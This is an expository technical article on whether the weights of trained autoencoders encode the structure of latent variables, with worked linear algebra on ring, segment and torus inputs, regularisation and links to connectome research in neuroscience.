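# Do the weights of a trained autoencoder encode the latent variables behind its inputs?

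## Autoencoders, weights, activations and latent variables

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Learning to copy the input is useful because the code holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network has to find a compact description of its data. Researchers have used autoencoders since the 1980s to compress images and speech and to extract features for other programs.

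People usually study what an autoencoder has learned by feeding it inputs and looking at the codes it produces. They can also look at the weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. Training on different data produces different weights, so the weights must contain some information about the data. It is much less obvious that this information can be read from the weights, or that it would reveal the latent variables that generated the data.

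### The network

The simplest autoencoder has a single hidden layer, a row of N units between input and output. The input x is a vector of m numbers, and each of its coordinates is an input channel. The encoder computes

h = φ(W_in x + b₁)

and the decoder computes

y = W_out h + b₂.

The encoder matrix W_in has N rows and m columns, and the decoder matrix W_out has m rows and N columns. The bias vectors b₁ and b₂ add constants. The function φ acts on each hidden unit separately. It may be nonlinear, like the hyperbolic tangent, or it may return its input unchanged, in which case the autoencoder is linear.

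Training starts from random weights and a set of T example inputs. The training program measures the reconstruction loss,

L = Σₛ ‖xₛ − yₛ‖²,

which is the squared difference between input and output, summed over all channels and all examples s. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. N has to be smaller than m for the result to be of interest. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, points out that a network with as many hidden units as channels could reach zero loss by passing its input straight through.

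After training, the weights are the same for every input, while the hidden activations, the N values in h, are computed anew for each one. The MIT notes compare the weights to a dictionary and the activations to the result of looking something up in it. They reserve the word "embedding", the network's representation of a data point, for the activations. This is ordinary usage, and it makes the idea that weights encode a variable sound slightly odd at first. Because the weights do not change with the input, they cannot hold a variable's current value, and any information they hold about the variable must be about its whole range.

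### An angle behind a hundred channels

A latent variable is a low-dimensional quantity that generates high-dimensional inputs. Farrell's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, gives an example from the eye, where some cells respond to motion in a preferred direction. Suppose an input has 100 such channels, with preferred directions 3.6 degrees apart. When something moves at 90 degrees, the channels that prefer directions near 90 respond strongly, those a little further off respond weakly, and those near 270 hardly respond at all.

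The input is a list of 100 numbers, all determined by a single number, the angle. As the angle goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the input vector moves through 100-dimensional space and returns to where it started, so the inputs form a closed loop. If the latent variable were a position along a corridor, the inputs would form a curve with two ends. This difference between a loop and a line is the sort of thing people mean by the shape or structure of a latent variable.

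The autoencoder receives only the 100 numbers, not the angle. With ten hidden units, W_in and W_out hold 1,000 weights each. Both the activations and the weights can be plotted as points in ten-dimensional space. For the activations, each input gives one point, its value of h. For the weights, each channel gives one point, its row of W_out, which holds the ten numbers by which the hidden units drive that channel. The weight plot therefore has exactly 100 points, however many inputs the training set contained. Farrell treats a weight matrix as a geometric object in this sense. If the weights reflect the angle, channels with neighbouring preferred directions should have neighbouring points, and the 100 points should form a ring.

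### PCA, and what a linear autoencoder learns

For a linear autoencoder, mathematicians worked out in the late 1980s what training is looking for. The answer takes a little linear algebra.

The covariance of two channels measures whether they rise and fall together. It is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the two channels' deviations from their own averages. Channels that prefer 90 and 93.6 degrees have a positive covariance. Channels with opposite preferences have a negative covariance if their tuning is narrow, because one is active only when the other is near its minimum. The covariance matrix C contains the covariances of all pairs, so for 100 channels it is a 100-by-100 table.

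An eigenvector of C is a direction u that C stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along that direction. Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. One eigenvector points along (1, 1), the direction in which both channels rise together, and has eigenvalue 1.8. The other points along (1, −1) and has eigenvalue 0.2. Keeping only each input's position along (1, 1) preserves 90 per cent of the total variance, more than any other single direction would.

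Principal component analysis, or PCA, does this in any number of dimensions. *A manifold learning perspective on representation learning* (2021) describes PCA as finding the direction of highest variance, then the direction of highest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. The first N directions span a flat N-dimensional slice of the input space, called the principal subspace. If the data have mean zero, no other flat N-dimensional slice through the origin has a smaller average squared distance to the data.

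Singular value decomposition, or SVD, gets to the same directions from the data table itself. Put the mean-subtracted inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X′, with m rows and T columns. The decomposition writes it as

X′ = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are patterns across channels and are the eigenvectors of C. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, whose squares are proportional to the variances. V records how much of each pattern each example contains.

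If φ is the identity, the network computes y = W_out W_in x, apart from the biases, which only account for the means. Each input is reduced to N numbers, so all the reconstructions lie in an N-dimensional subspace, and the best the network can do is project each input orthogonally onto the principal subspace. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, derived the optimal weights from the SVD of the data ("auto-association" was the older name for what an autoencoder does). Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, then showed that the loss has only one minimum, the projection onto the principal subspace. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the loss still decreases in some direction, so gradient descent has no suboptimal local minimum to get stuck in. They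 also showed that the reconstruction error for an input the network has never seen is exactly that input's distance from the subspace.

The minimum determines the product W_out W_in uniquely, but not the two matrices separately. Doubling every weight in W_in and halving every weight in W_out leaves the outputs unchanged. More generally, W_in can be multiplied by any invertible N-by-N matrix, which mixes the code, as long as W_out is multiplied by the inverse, which unmixes it. PCA picks out particular perpendicular axes for the principal subspace, whereas a linear autoencoder need only find the subspace, a distinction that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls essential. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) states that these networks cannot learn the principal directions themselves when trained on reconstruction alone. Baldi and Hornik expected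 the mixing matrix that training arrives at to look "rather 'random'", and thought this was why people who ran early simulations had not noticed the connection with PCA.

With one valid choice of weights, W_out consists of the first N columns of U, and the hidden activations are the matching parts of Σ and Vᵀ. The weights then hold the patterns across channels, and the activations hold the amount of each pattern in each example, so an analyst can study the patterns without the amounts. But training may produce weights that mix these patterns together. The exact correspondence is also limited to linear networks. *Nonlinear autoassociation is not equivalent to PCA* reports that autoencoders with a nonlinear φ behave differently from PCA and can be better at extracting latent variables.

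### Where the question came from

The question came out of neuroscience. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses that connect them. Better microscopes and image analysis have led to a series of large connectomes. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects that researchers will commonly know far more about a nervous system's structure than about its function. Farrell, Recanatesi, Reid, Mihalas and Shea-Brown asked whether one can infer what a circuit does from its wiring.

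They narrowed this to a case they could analyse. Many sensory pathways pass a large signal through a small number of cells, and theorists often describe such a circuit as picking out the latent variables behind the signal. Farrell asks whether the structure of those variables can be extracted from the connectome, and uses an autoencoder as the simplest circuit that compresses anything. This is difficult because many different sets of weights do the same job. The group concluded that the structure can still be recovered under conditions that include keeping the weights small.

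For real brains, it is still an open question how far connectivity alone can inform an understanding of neural computation, as Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) noted in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network of 45,669 neurons with the measured wiring of the fly's motion pathways, left 734 parameters free, and trained those parameters to detect motion in video. The model's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 studies. When they kept the wiring but drew the parameters at random instead of training them on the task, the model still predicted well which cells prefer brightening and which prefer dimming, but it predicted direction selectivity poorly.

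Seung analysed the connections of six cell types in the fly's optic lobe and predicted that they belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. In their review *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) report that recordings in living flies later verified the prediction for three of those types, the Dm3 cells. They add that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of their connection, and that a wiring diagram does not specify how excitable the cells are or which chemical signals are modulating them.

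An artificial autoencoder has none of these gaps. Every weight is known exactly, and an experimenter who generated the inputs also knows the latent variable. Experimenters can therefore use it to test fairly whether ambiguity in the weights is enough by itself to prevent recovery of the latent variable. A success would be, as Farrell says, a proof of concept, under conditions that no connectome yet offers.

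### What "the weights encode the variable" can mean

People who say that weights encode a latent variable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim, which Farrell and colleagues argue for, is that an analyst with the trained weights and a suitable method can recover the variable's structure, such as whether it lies on a circle or a line. This claim depends on the method as well as the weights, since one method may show a clear ring where another shows a tangle. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this dependence on measurement the starting point for any inference about how a network works.

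A bolder claim is that the analyst needs no data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) distinguishes methods that study a network's responses to inputs from methods that inspect its weights directly. It takes the second approach, using SVD to decompose the weights of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. This avoids running a large dataset through the model. But the analysis is free of data only in a narrow sense, because the training data shaped the weights. The analyst also needs information from outside the weights to name what they encode. The rows of W_out may form a visible ring, for example, but nothing in them shows whether the ring represents direction of motion or time of day. To tell which, the analyst has to know what at least some of the channels respond to.

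The strongest claim is that the network uses the variable. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is present in a system from information that later stages of the computation use. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Similarly, when a probe, a small model that predicts a variable from hidden activations, succeeds, it shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers usually remove or alter the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

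This objection also applies to weights, even though every output depends on them. In a linear autoencoder whose decoder rows form a clean ring, we can stretch W_out with an invertible matrix and undo the stretch in W_in without changing any output. With a finite number of channels, a severe enough stretch can squash the ring until a method that relies on distances between neighbouring points no longer finds it. Because the network reconstructs its inputs just as well without a legible ring, finding one does not show that the reconstruction depends on it.

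## Building a test case whose latent variable is known

An experimenter can check an interpretation of trained weights by choosing the latent variable first and generating the inputs from it. If the variable was an angle and the weights appear to show a line with two ends, the interpretation is wrong. Farrell's dissertation describes a family of such inputs, and Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2021) published the study as *Autoencoder networks extract latent variables and encode these variables in their connectomes*. The inputs are regular enough that one can use linear algebra to predict most of what a linear autoencoder's weights should contain before training it.

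### Tuning curves on four spaces

The recipe starts with a space, such as a circle, and draws values of the latent variable θ uniformly from it. Each input channel k has a preferred value z_k, its centre, and responds according to its tuning curve:

g_k(θ) ∝ exp(−d(θ, z_k)² / σ²).

Here d is the distance between θ and the centre z_k, and σ sets the width. The response peaks when θ equals z_k and falls to 37 per cent of the peak at a distance of σ. The centres are evenly spaced.

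Farrell uses four spaces, which differ only in how they measure distance:

- On the ring, d is the shorter way round, so 350 degrees and 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart.
- On the line segment from 0 to 1, d is the ordinary difference. The first centre sits at 0 and the last at 1.
- On the cylinder there are two latent variables, one on a ring and one on a segment, and the centres form a grid.
- On the torus both variables are angles, so the grid wraps around in both directions.

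In the two-variable cases, the squared distance is the sum of the squared distances along each variable. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each channel's response is a tuning curve in θ₁ multiplied by a tuning curve in θ₂.

Running the segment as well as the ring is worthwhile because a method that produced a loop from any set of weights would always pass the ring test, and only the segment would reveal the flaw.

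The number of channels m has to be large, because the weight plot has only one point per channel and a few points cannot show a curve that winds through ten dimensions. With ten hidden units, Farrell mostly used 100 channels for one latent variable and 400, in a 20-by-20 grid, for two. The minimum depends on the method used to read the weights.

### The ring gives sines and cosines

Since a linear autoencoder learns the principal subspace, predicting its weights comes down, apart from the mixing, to finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C. With plenty of samples, the entries of C are

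C_jk = ⟨g_j(θ) g_k(θ)⟩ − μ_j μ_k,

where the angle brackets mean an average over θ and μ_k is the mean response of channel k.

Suppose we move both channels ℓ places round the ring. Their responses to θ are now the responses that the original pair would have given to an angle ℓ places further back. But θ is uniform, and an average over a full turn is the same wherever the turn begins, so the average product does not change. By the same argument every channel has the same mean. Hence

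C_{j+ℓ, k+ℓ} = C_jk,

with channel numbers wrapping round after the last. The covariance of two channels depends only on how many places apart they are.

A matrix with this property is a circulant matrix. *What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) explains that the first row determines the whole matrix, because each later row is the row above shifted one place, with the last entry moving to the front. The discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, diagonalises every circulant matrix, so the eigenvectors are waves.

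This is easy to check directly. Write c(d) for the covariance of two channels d places apart, and note that c(d) = c(−d). Take a vector v whose entries follow a cosine that completes f cycles around the ring, v_k = cos(2πfk/m). Then

(Cv)_j = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πf(j + d)/m) = cos(2πfj/m) · Σ_d c(d) cos(2πfd/m).

The second step expands the cosine of a sum. The terms containing sines cancel in pairs because c(d) is the same in both directions. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a number, κ_f, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ_f. The sine wave with the same f has the same eigenvalue.

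Nothing so far depends on the Gaussian shape. It only matters that all the channels share one tuning curve, shifted to different centres. The shape decides which waves come first. If the tuning curve contains a component a_f cos(fθ), and has no detail finer than the spacing of the channels, then

κ_f = m a_f² / 4.

For a Gaussian much narrower than the ring, with σ in radians, this makes κ_f proportional to exp(−f²σ²/2). Slow waves always have the most variance, but narrower tuning spreads the variance over more waves. With σ = 1, waves with two cycles have 22 per cent of the variance of waves with one cycle, and waves with three have less than 2 per cent. With σ = 0.5, the figures are 69 and 37 per cent. The constant vector is also an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is almost zero because evenly spaced tuning curves add up to nearly the same total at every angle.

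With ten hidden units, the network keeps the sine and cosine waves with one to five cycles. The matrix U_N has the leading N eigenvectors as its columns. Row k gives each wave's value at channel k, and as k goes once around the ring, the row traces a closed loop. The first pair of waves alone would give a circle. The other four pairs oscillate faster, so the loop winds through ten dimensions.

Coiling of this sort is common in neural data. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that two broad families of codes found in the brain produce shapes so far from flat that the usual methods, which fit lines and planes, would miss them completely. Farrell therefore analyses the weights with Isomap, which follows a curve from neighbour to neighbour.

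### Eight channels worked by hand

A smaller ring makes all of this concrete. Take m = 8, with centres z_k = 0, 45, 90, …, 315 degrees for k = 0 to 7, and replace the Gaussian by a curve with just two waves in it:

g_k(θ) = √2 [cos(θ − z_k) + ½ cos 2(θ − z_k)].

The responses have mean zero, so negative values mean below-average activity. At θ = 0 the input vector is (2.12, 1, −0.71, −1, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 1). The channel centred at 0 responds most, followed by its two neighbours.

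To get the covariances, we average products of cosines over a full turn. Two waves with the same number of cycles, shifted by δ relative to each other, average to half the cosine of the shift. Waves with different numbers of cycles average to zero. For two channels whose centres differ by δ this leaves

C = cos δ + ¼ cos 2δ.

The first row of the covariance matrix is therefore

1.25, 0.707, −0.25, −0.707, −0.75, −0.707, −0.25, 0.707.

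The other seven rows are shifts of this one. Eight evenly spaced values of θ give these averages exactly, so reproducing the matrix on a computer does not require a large random sample.

The one-cycle cosine has entries 1, 0.707, 0, −0.707, −1, −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Multiplying the first row by it, entry by entry, gives 1.25, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which sum to 4. The cosine's first entry is 1, so the eigenvalue is 4. The eight eigenvalues are 4, 4, 1, 1 and four zeros. They add up to 10, the total variance of eight channels with variance 1.25 each. Two hidden units could keep 80 per cent of that variance, and four could keep all of it.

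Eigenvectors conventionally have length 1, which means dividing each wave by 2. The coordinates of the eight channels are then as follows.

| Channel | Centre | First pair (one cycle) | Second pair (two cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 1 | 45° | (0.354, 0.354) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | 90° | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |
| 3 | 135° | (−0.354, 0.354) | (0, −0.5) |
| 4 | 180° | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
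| 5 | 225° | (−0.354, −0.354) | (0, 0.5) |
| 6 | 270° | (0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |
| 7 | 315° | (0.354, −0.354) | (0, −0.5) |

The first pair places the channels at the corners of a regular octagon of radius 0.5, in the order of their centres. The second pair goes round the circle twice, so opposite channels, such as 0 and 4, land on the same point. Someone who plotted only the second pair would see four points and conclude that the data had four states.

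The two eigenvalues in each pair are equal, so the choice of sine and cosine is arbitrary. Any rotated pair works equally well and only rotates the octagon. The numbering of the channels is also arbitrary, so an experimenter can shuffle them before handing over the weights. The analyst then has to find their order, but the channels still form an octagon.

### The segment and its open ends

On a segment, the ends break the symmetry. When θ runs from 0 to 1, it covers only half the tuning curve of the channel centred at 0, so that channel's mean response is about half that of a channel in the middle. Farrell therefore lets θ range from −s to 1 + s, while the centres stay between 0 and 1. If s is large enough, θ covers nearly the whole curve of every channel, and the shifting argument holds approximately. It becomes exact if the tuning curves drop to zero beyond some distance. But the simulations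 used s = 0, so the symmetry held only roughly.

The covariance again depends only on how far apart two channels are, but now there is no wrapping, and the first and last channels are as far apart as any two can be. Such a matrix, constant along each descending diagonal, is called Toeplitz. There is no general formula for the eigenvectors of Toeplitz matrices. There is one for the special case in which each channel covaries only with itself and its immediate neighbours. Entry j of the k-th eigenvector is then proportional to

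sin(jkπ / (m + 1)).

The first eigenvector is a single hump and the second is one full wave. Farrell cites a theorem of Böttcher, Grudsky and Maksimenko that, as m grows, the leading eigenvectors of matrices with more nonzero diagonals approach the same sines. But the theorem requires a fixed number of nonzero diagonals, so it applies only if one narrows the tuning curves as one adds channels.

The segment test requires the rows of U_N to lie on a curve whose two ends stay apart. Farrell did not prove this, but the dissertation reports numerical tests in which the first and last rows were further apart than adjacent rows. When m exceeded N by enough, they were also further apart than rows two places from each other.

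The distances calculated from the sine formula support only the first of these observations in general. With m = 100 and N = 10, the last row is 1.6 times as far from the first row as the second row is, while the third row is 1.9 times as far. A method that linked each point to its two nearest neighbours would therefore join the ends and produce a ring. The ends of the curve are close together because every sine is close to zero at both ends of the segment, which puts both ends of the curve near the origin.

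Wider tuning probably fixes the test. The best evidence comes from work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from how often pairs of words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) considered words evenly spaced along a line, such as the names of years. They assumed that the association between two words falls off exponentially with distance, and derived the eigenvectors exactly in the limit of many words.

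The leading wave in their solution does not vanish at the ends. If the association decays over half the length of the line, the wave is at 90 per cent of its peak at one end and minus 90 per cent at the other. If it decays over a twentieth of the length, the values are plus and minus 28 per cent. In both cases, the gap between the ends stays the same as the number of words grows, while the spacing between neighbours shrinks towards zero. This does not prove the same for Farrell's segment, because Gaussian tuning curves do not produce an exponential covariance, but it suggests that the ends stay apart as long as the tuning curves cover a fair share of the segment. It is also consistent with the simulations, in which a line appeared in the trained weights.

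### Torus and cylinder

On a torus with p channels along each side, so that m = p², the responses are products of ring responses and the two angles are independent. Averages of products therefore split into products of averages. If R is the p-by-p covariance matrix of a single ring, μ the mean response of its channels and J a p-by-p matrix of ones, Farrell obtains

C = R⊗R + μ² R⊗J + μ² J⊗R.

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times the whole right-hand matrix. For two vectors, u⊗v lists every product of an entry of u with an entry of v.

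The eigenvectors of C are the products u⊗v, where u and v are each either a wave on the ring or the constant vector. The proof uses the fact that the entries of a ring wave sum to zero, so J maps every wave to zero and only rescales the constant vector. This result is exact, like the one for the single ring.

For Gaussian tuning, a product with f₁ cycles in one angle and f₂ in the other has an eigenvalue roughly proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)σ²/2). The largest eigenvalues therefore belong to the four waves that complete one cycle in one angle and don't vary with the other. Two of these waves give a circle for θ₁ and the other two give a circle for θ₂. Together the circles form a torus in four dimensions, so the autoencoder needs at least four hidden units to represent it. Ten hidden units capture those four waves, the next four products, and two from a further group of four. The products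 in that group have equal eigenvalues, so which two they capture is a matter of chance.

The mean response μ affects whether the torus is visible in a small network. If μ is zero, as in the eight-channel example, only R⊗R is left, and the leading eigenvectors are products such as cos θ₁ cos θ₂. These products stay the same when both angles shift by half a turn, so channels separated by that shift fall on the same point unless N is large enough to include further products. An experimenter using a small network should therefore choose tuning curves with a nonzero mean, such as Farrell's Gaussians.

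Farrell had a formula for the cylinder only when the mean was zero, and relied on computation otherwise. The computed eigenvectors looked like those of a torus with a gap that turned it into a cylinder.

Let M be the segment's matrix of average products, without the means subtracted. For any ring wave u with eigenvalue κ and any vector w along the segment, C(u⊗w) = κ u⊗(Mw). So whenever w is an eigenvector of M, u⊗w is an eigenvector of C. In the leading pair of this kind, the channels at each position along the cylinder lie on a circle whose radius is given by the matching entry of w. All the entries of M are positive, so those of the leading w are too, and none of the circles collapses to a point. This settles the question for the cylinder's round direction. Whether the circles at its two ends stay apart is the same problem that remains unsolved for the segment.

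### How regular the inputs have to be

The exact results require evenly spaced centres, identical tuning curves and uniform sampling, and real data rarely have any of these. Studies of language give some idea of how much irregularity the ring can tolerate, because words can serve as channels. Karkada and colleagues model a vocabulary in which each word appears more often around a particular time of year, as "ski" does in winter. If these times are evenly spaced, averaging over the year gives a circulant matrix, by the same calculation as for the ring.

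Measured statistics come close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted how often the names of months occur together in 17 million words of Wikipedia. A matrix that depends only on the number of months between two names accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the measured one. In the leading pair of dimensions, successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 for a perfect ring. In the pair where the months go around twice, they were 66 degrees apart, compared with 60.

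Karkada and colleagues have no formula for unevenly spaced centres, but they computed the eigenvectors for the 48 contiguous US states, whose centres are scattered irregularly. The leading eigenvectors still varied slowly across the country. An experimenter who draws the centres at random should expect a distorted ring and will have to compute the eigenvectors numerically.

More channels help here as well. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary, the months still formed a ring in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that follow the seasons. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, so damage to a fixed number of entries matters less as their number grows. The same is true of the ring of tuning curves, since κ_f is proportional to m.

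Shapes other than rings and tori also have known answers. Storan and colleagues proved that if a symmetry can map any word in a family to any other without changing the statistics, it determines the form of the eigenvectors. On a sphere, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines, which come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. Channels tuned to directions in three-dimensional space would therefore be another test case, and a network would need at least three hidden units to show the sphere.

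## Removing the ambiguity in the weights

The octagon in the eight-channel example came from using the eigenvectors as the columns of W_out. Training can produce many other weights that reconstruct the inputs equally well, and with some of them the ring is no longer recognisable. An analyst needs to either prevent training from producing those weights or transform them afterwards to recover the ring.

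### Stretching the ring

Recall that one layer can mix the code with any invertible N-by-N matrix A if the other layer unmixes it. With W_out A, A⁻¹W_in and A⁻¹b₁ in place of W_out, W_in and b₁, the output for every input x is

W_out A (A⁻¹W_in x + A⁻¹b₁) + b₂ = W_out (W_in x + b₁) + b₂,

which is what it was before. No collection of inputs and outputs, however large, can show which A a network has. When the principal subspace is unique, the optimal weights of a linear autoencoder are exactly those of the form W_out = U_N A and W_in = A⁻¹U_Nᵀ.

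Any such A combines rotations or reflections with a stretch along perpendicular directions. Rotations and reflections preserve every distance between the rows of W_out, so only the stretch can distort the shape.

In the eight-channel ring with N = 2, setting A = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first coordinate of every decoder row by ten. Channel 1 moves from (0.354, 0.354) to (3.54, 0.354), while channels 2 and 6 stay at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) because their first coordinates are zero. The distance from channel 2 to its neighbour on the ring, channel 1, grows from 0.38 to 3.5, but channel 6, on the opposite side of the ring, is still only 1.0 away. The eight points now form three clumps (7, 0 and 1; 3, 4 and 5; 2 and 6), so a method that links nearest neighbours will join channel 2 to channel 6 before joining it to channel 1.

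The encoder has the opposite distortion. In its columns, channels 0 and 4 are only 0.1 apart, while each is 0.35 from its true neighbours. Someone who read both matrices would get two different wrong answers, even though the network reconstructs its inputs as well as before.

A ring with more points can be stretched further before its two sides come closer together than true neighbours. With 100 channels on the same circle, that would take a stretch of more than about 30. Under this A, true neighbours along the flat side of the ellipse would be less than a third as far apart as the two sides, so the ring would stay intact.

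### What the L2 penalty does

L2 regularisation adds λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²) to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in W. Suppose for a moment that the network still reconstructs as well as it can, so that its weights are U_N A and A⁻¹U_Nᵀ. If A stretches by factors a₁, …, a_N, the squared weights add up to

Σᵢ (aᵢ² + 1/aᵢ²).

Each term is at least 2 and equals 2 only when aᵢ = 1, so the total is smallest exactly when A is a rotation or reflection. In the example, A = diag(10, 1) gives a total of 102.01, compared with 4 for the octagon.

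The penalty also affects the reconstruction, because smaller weights give smaller outputs. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* analyses both effects together. Its central result, the Transpose Theorem, is that W_in = W_outᵀ at every point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero.

The proof is short. Write P = W_out W_in for the whole network and G = (I − P)X′X′ᵀ, where X′ is the table of mean-subtracted inputs. Setting the two gradients to zero gives

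λW_in = W_outᵀG and λW_out = GW_inᵀ.

With the second equation, G can be rewritten as

G = (I − P)X′X′ᵀ(I − P)ᵀ + λW_out W_outᵀ.

Both terms are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so the same holds for G. Now transpose the second equation, which gives λW_outᵀ = W_in G, and subtract it from the first:

(W_in − W_outᵀ)(G + λI) = 0.

All the eigenvalues of G + λI are at least λ, so this matrix is invertible and W_in − W_outᵀ must be zero.

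The weights themselves follow from this. Since W_in = W_outᵀ, the matrix P is symmetric. Since G is symmetric too, P commutes with X′X′ᵀ, and the two matrices share a set of eigenvectors. Along the i-th of these, let p be the fraction of the signal that the network passes on, and let Σᵢ be the singular value of the data. This direction contributes

Σᵢ²(1 − p)² + 2λp

to the loss, which is smallest at p = 1 − λ/Σᵢ². If Σᵢ² is below λ, the best choice is p = 0, and the network drops the direction altogether. At the minimum,

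W_out = U(I − λΣ⁻²)^½ Oᵀ,

where U and Σ contain only the directions that the network keeps. The columns of O are perpendicular and have length 1. If all N directions survive, O is a rotation or a reflection, and that is all that remains of the ambiguity.

### Choosing λ

The formula applies to a loss summed over examples, where Σᵢ² grows with the size of the training set. Many programs average the loss instead, which makes the shrinkage factor √(1 − λ/κ), where κ is the variance along each direction. Copying a value of λ from one convention to the other changes the effective strength of the regularization by a factor of T, the number of examples.

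For example, in the eight-channel ring with N = 4 and an averaged loss, the first pair of waves has variance 4 and the second has variance 1.

| λ | Factor for the first pair | Factor for the second pair | Distance to a true neighbour, relative to the opposite channel | Variance lost in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (with A a rotation) | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 6% |
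| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.38 | 40% |

A larger λ shrinks fast waves more than slow ones, which removes the coils from the loop and makes the ring easier to see, but it also makes the reconstruction worse. At λ = 2 the second pair is gone and the decoder rows form the plain octagon again, at 0.71 times its original size.

Losing the weaker waves can be a disadvantage. On a torus whose channels have zero mean response, only the weaker waves separate channels that are half a turn apart in both angles, and a large λ removes those waves first.

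λ is harder to choose with smooth tuning curves than in the small example, because the variances fall quickly as the number of cycles increases. With 100 Gaussian channels that have a peak response of 1 and a width of σ = 1 radian, the five-cycle waves have a variance of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Farrell and colleagues used λ = 4 × 10⁻⁶ in their simulations. On an averaged loss, that value would shrink the five-cycle waves by 7 per cent, and λ = 10⁻⁴ would delete them.

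### Equal pairs

*Loss Landscapes* assumes that the singular values of the data are all different. On a ring they come in equal pairs, so the theorem about the form of the weights does not strictly apply. However, the proof that W_in = W_outᵀ and the calculation of p above do not use this assumption. The formula for the minimum also still holds, where U is any valid choice of eigenvectors.

When the singular values are distinct, an SVD of W_out returns the principal directions, apart from their signs. If two are equal, an analyst can't identify the individual eigenvectors for that pair, because the choice of sine and cosine is as arbitrary as it was for the octagon. Both shrink by the same factor, so the choice still has no effect on the distances.

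Ties do matter when the hidden layer has room for only part of a tied group. With N = 3, the eight-channel network keeps the first pair and a single wave from the second, whose phase depends on the starting weights. In one run the third coordinate may separate channels 0 and 2 by 1.0, and in another it may not separate them at all. The network avoids this only if the smallest variance it keeps is larger than the largest it drops. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) states this condition for networks of this kind. Farrell's ten hidden units meet it on the ring, where they hold five complete pairs, but not on the torus, where they hold only two waves from a group of four.

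### Penalties that also remove rotations

*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) analyses two other penalties that also remove the rotation. One gives every hidden unit its own λ, each larger than the last. The total loss is then lowest when the least penalised unit represents the direction with the most variance, the next unit represents the direction with the second most, and so on. The other is a version of nested dropout, which switches off all the hidden units after a randomly chosen one. Averaging the loss over these cut-offs makes the first unit useful on its own, the first two useful as a pair, and so on.

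With both methods, each column of W_out equals one principal direction, up to length and sign, if the variances are distinct. On a ring, the phase within each pair would remain undetermined.

The "eventually" in the title refers to how long this takes. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly and then has to turn the axes within it. Bao and colleagues picture the loss as a narrow circular valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. They measured the imbalance by the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, and showed that for nested dropout it is at least

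8κ₁(N − 1)² / (κ₁ − κ_N),

where κ₁ and κ_N are the largest and smallest variances that the network keeps. With ten hidden units this is already more than 600. In an experiment with 1,000 channels, both methods failed at the larger hidden layers to come even roughly into line with the principal directions within 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss gave almost no sign of the problem, because the reconstruction was good long before the axes were right. Bao and colleagues found a much faster alternative, which adds a small rotation to every gradient step without affecting the reconstruction.

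Removing the ambiguity isn't necessary for identifying a shape, since a rotated ring is still a ring. It matters for working out what a single hidden unit does, but even then, an SVD of W_out after ordinary L2 training gives the same directions with very little computation.

### Training without a penalty

Farrell and colleagues report that random starting weights were often enough to give recoverable structure without a penalty, but they do not show the data. They suggest several possible reasons, including the choice of starting weights and a tendency of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to find small weights. SGD is the usual training method, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples. More recent work supports the explanation based on starting weights and counts against the one based on SGD.

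The starting weights matter because training preserves something about them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, study the matrix

Q = W_outᵀW_out − W_in W_inᵀ,

which measures how much heavier the decoder is than the encoder. If the training steps are infinitely small, Q never changes. The two terms grow or shrink by exactly the same amount, whatever the data.

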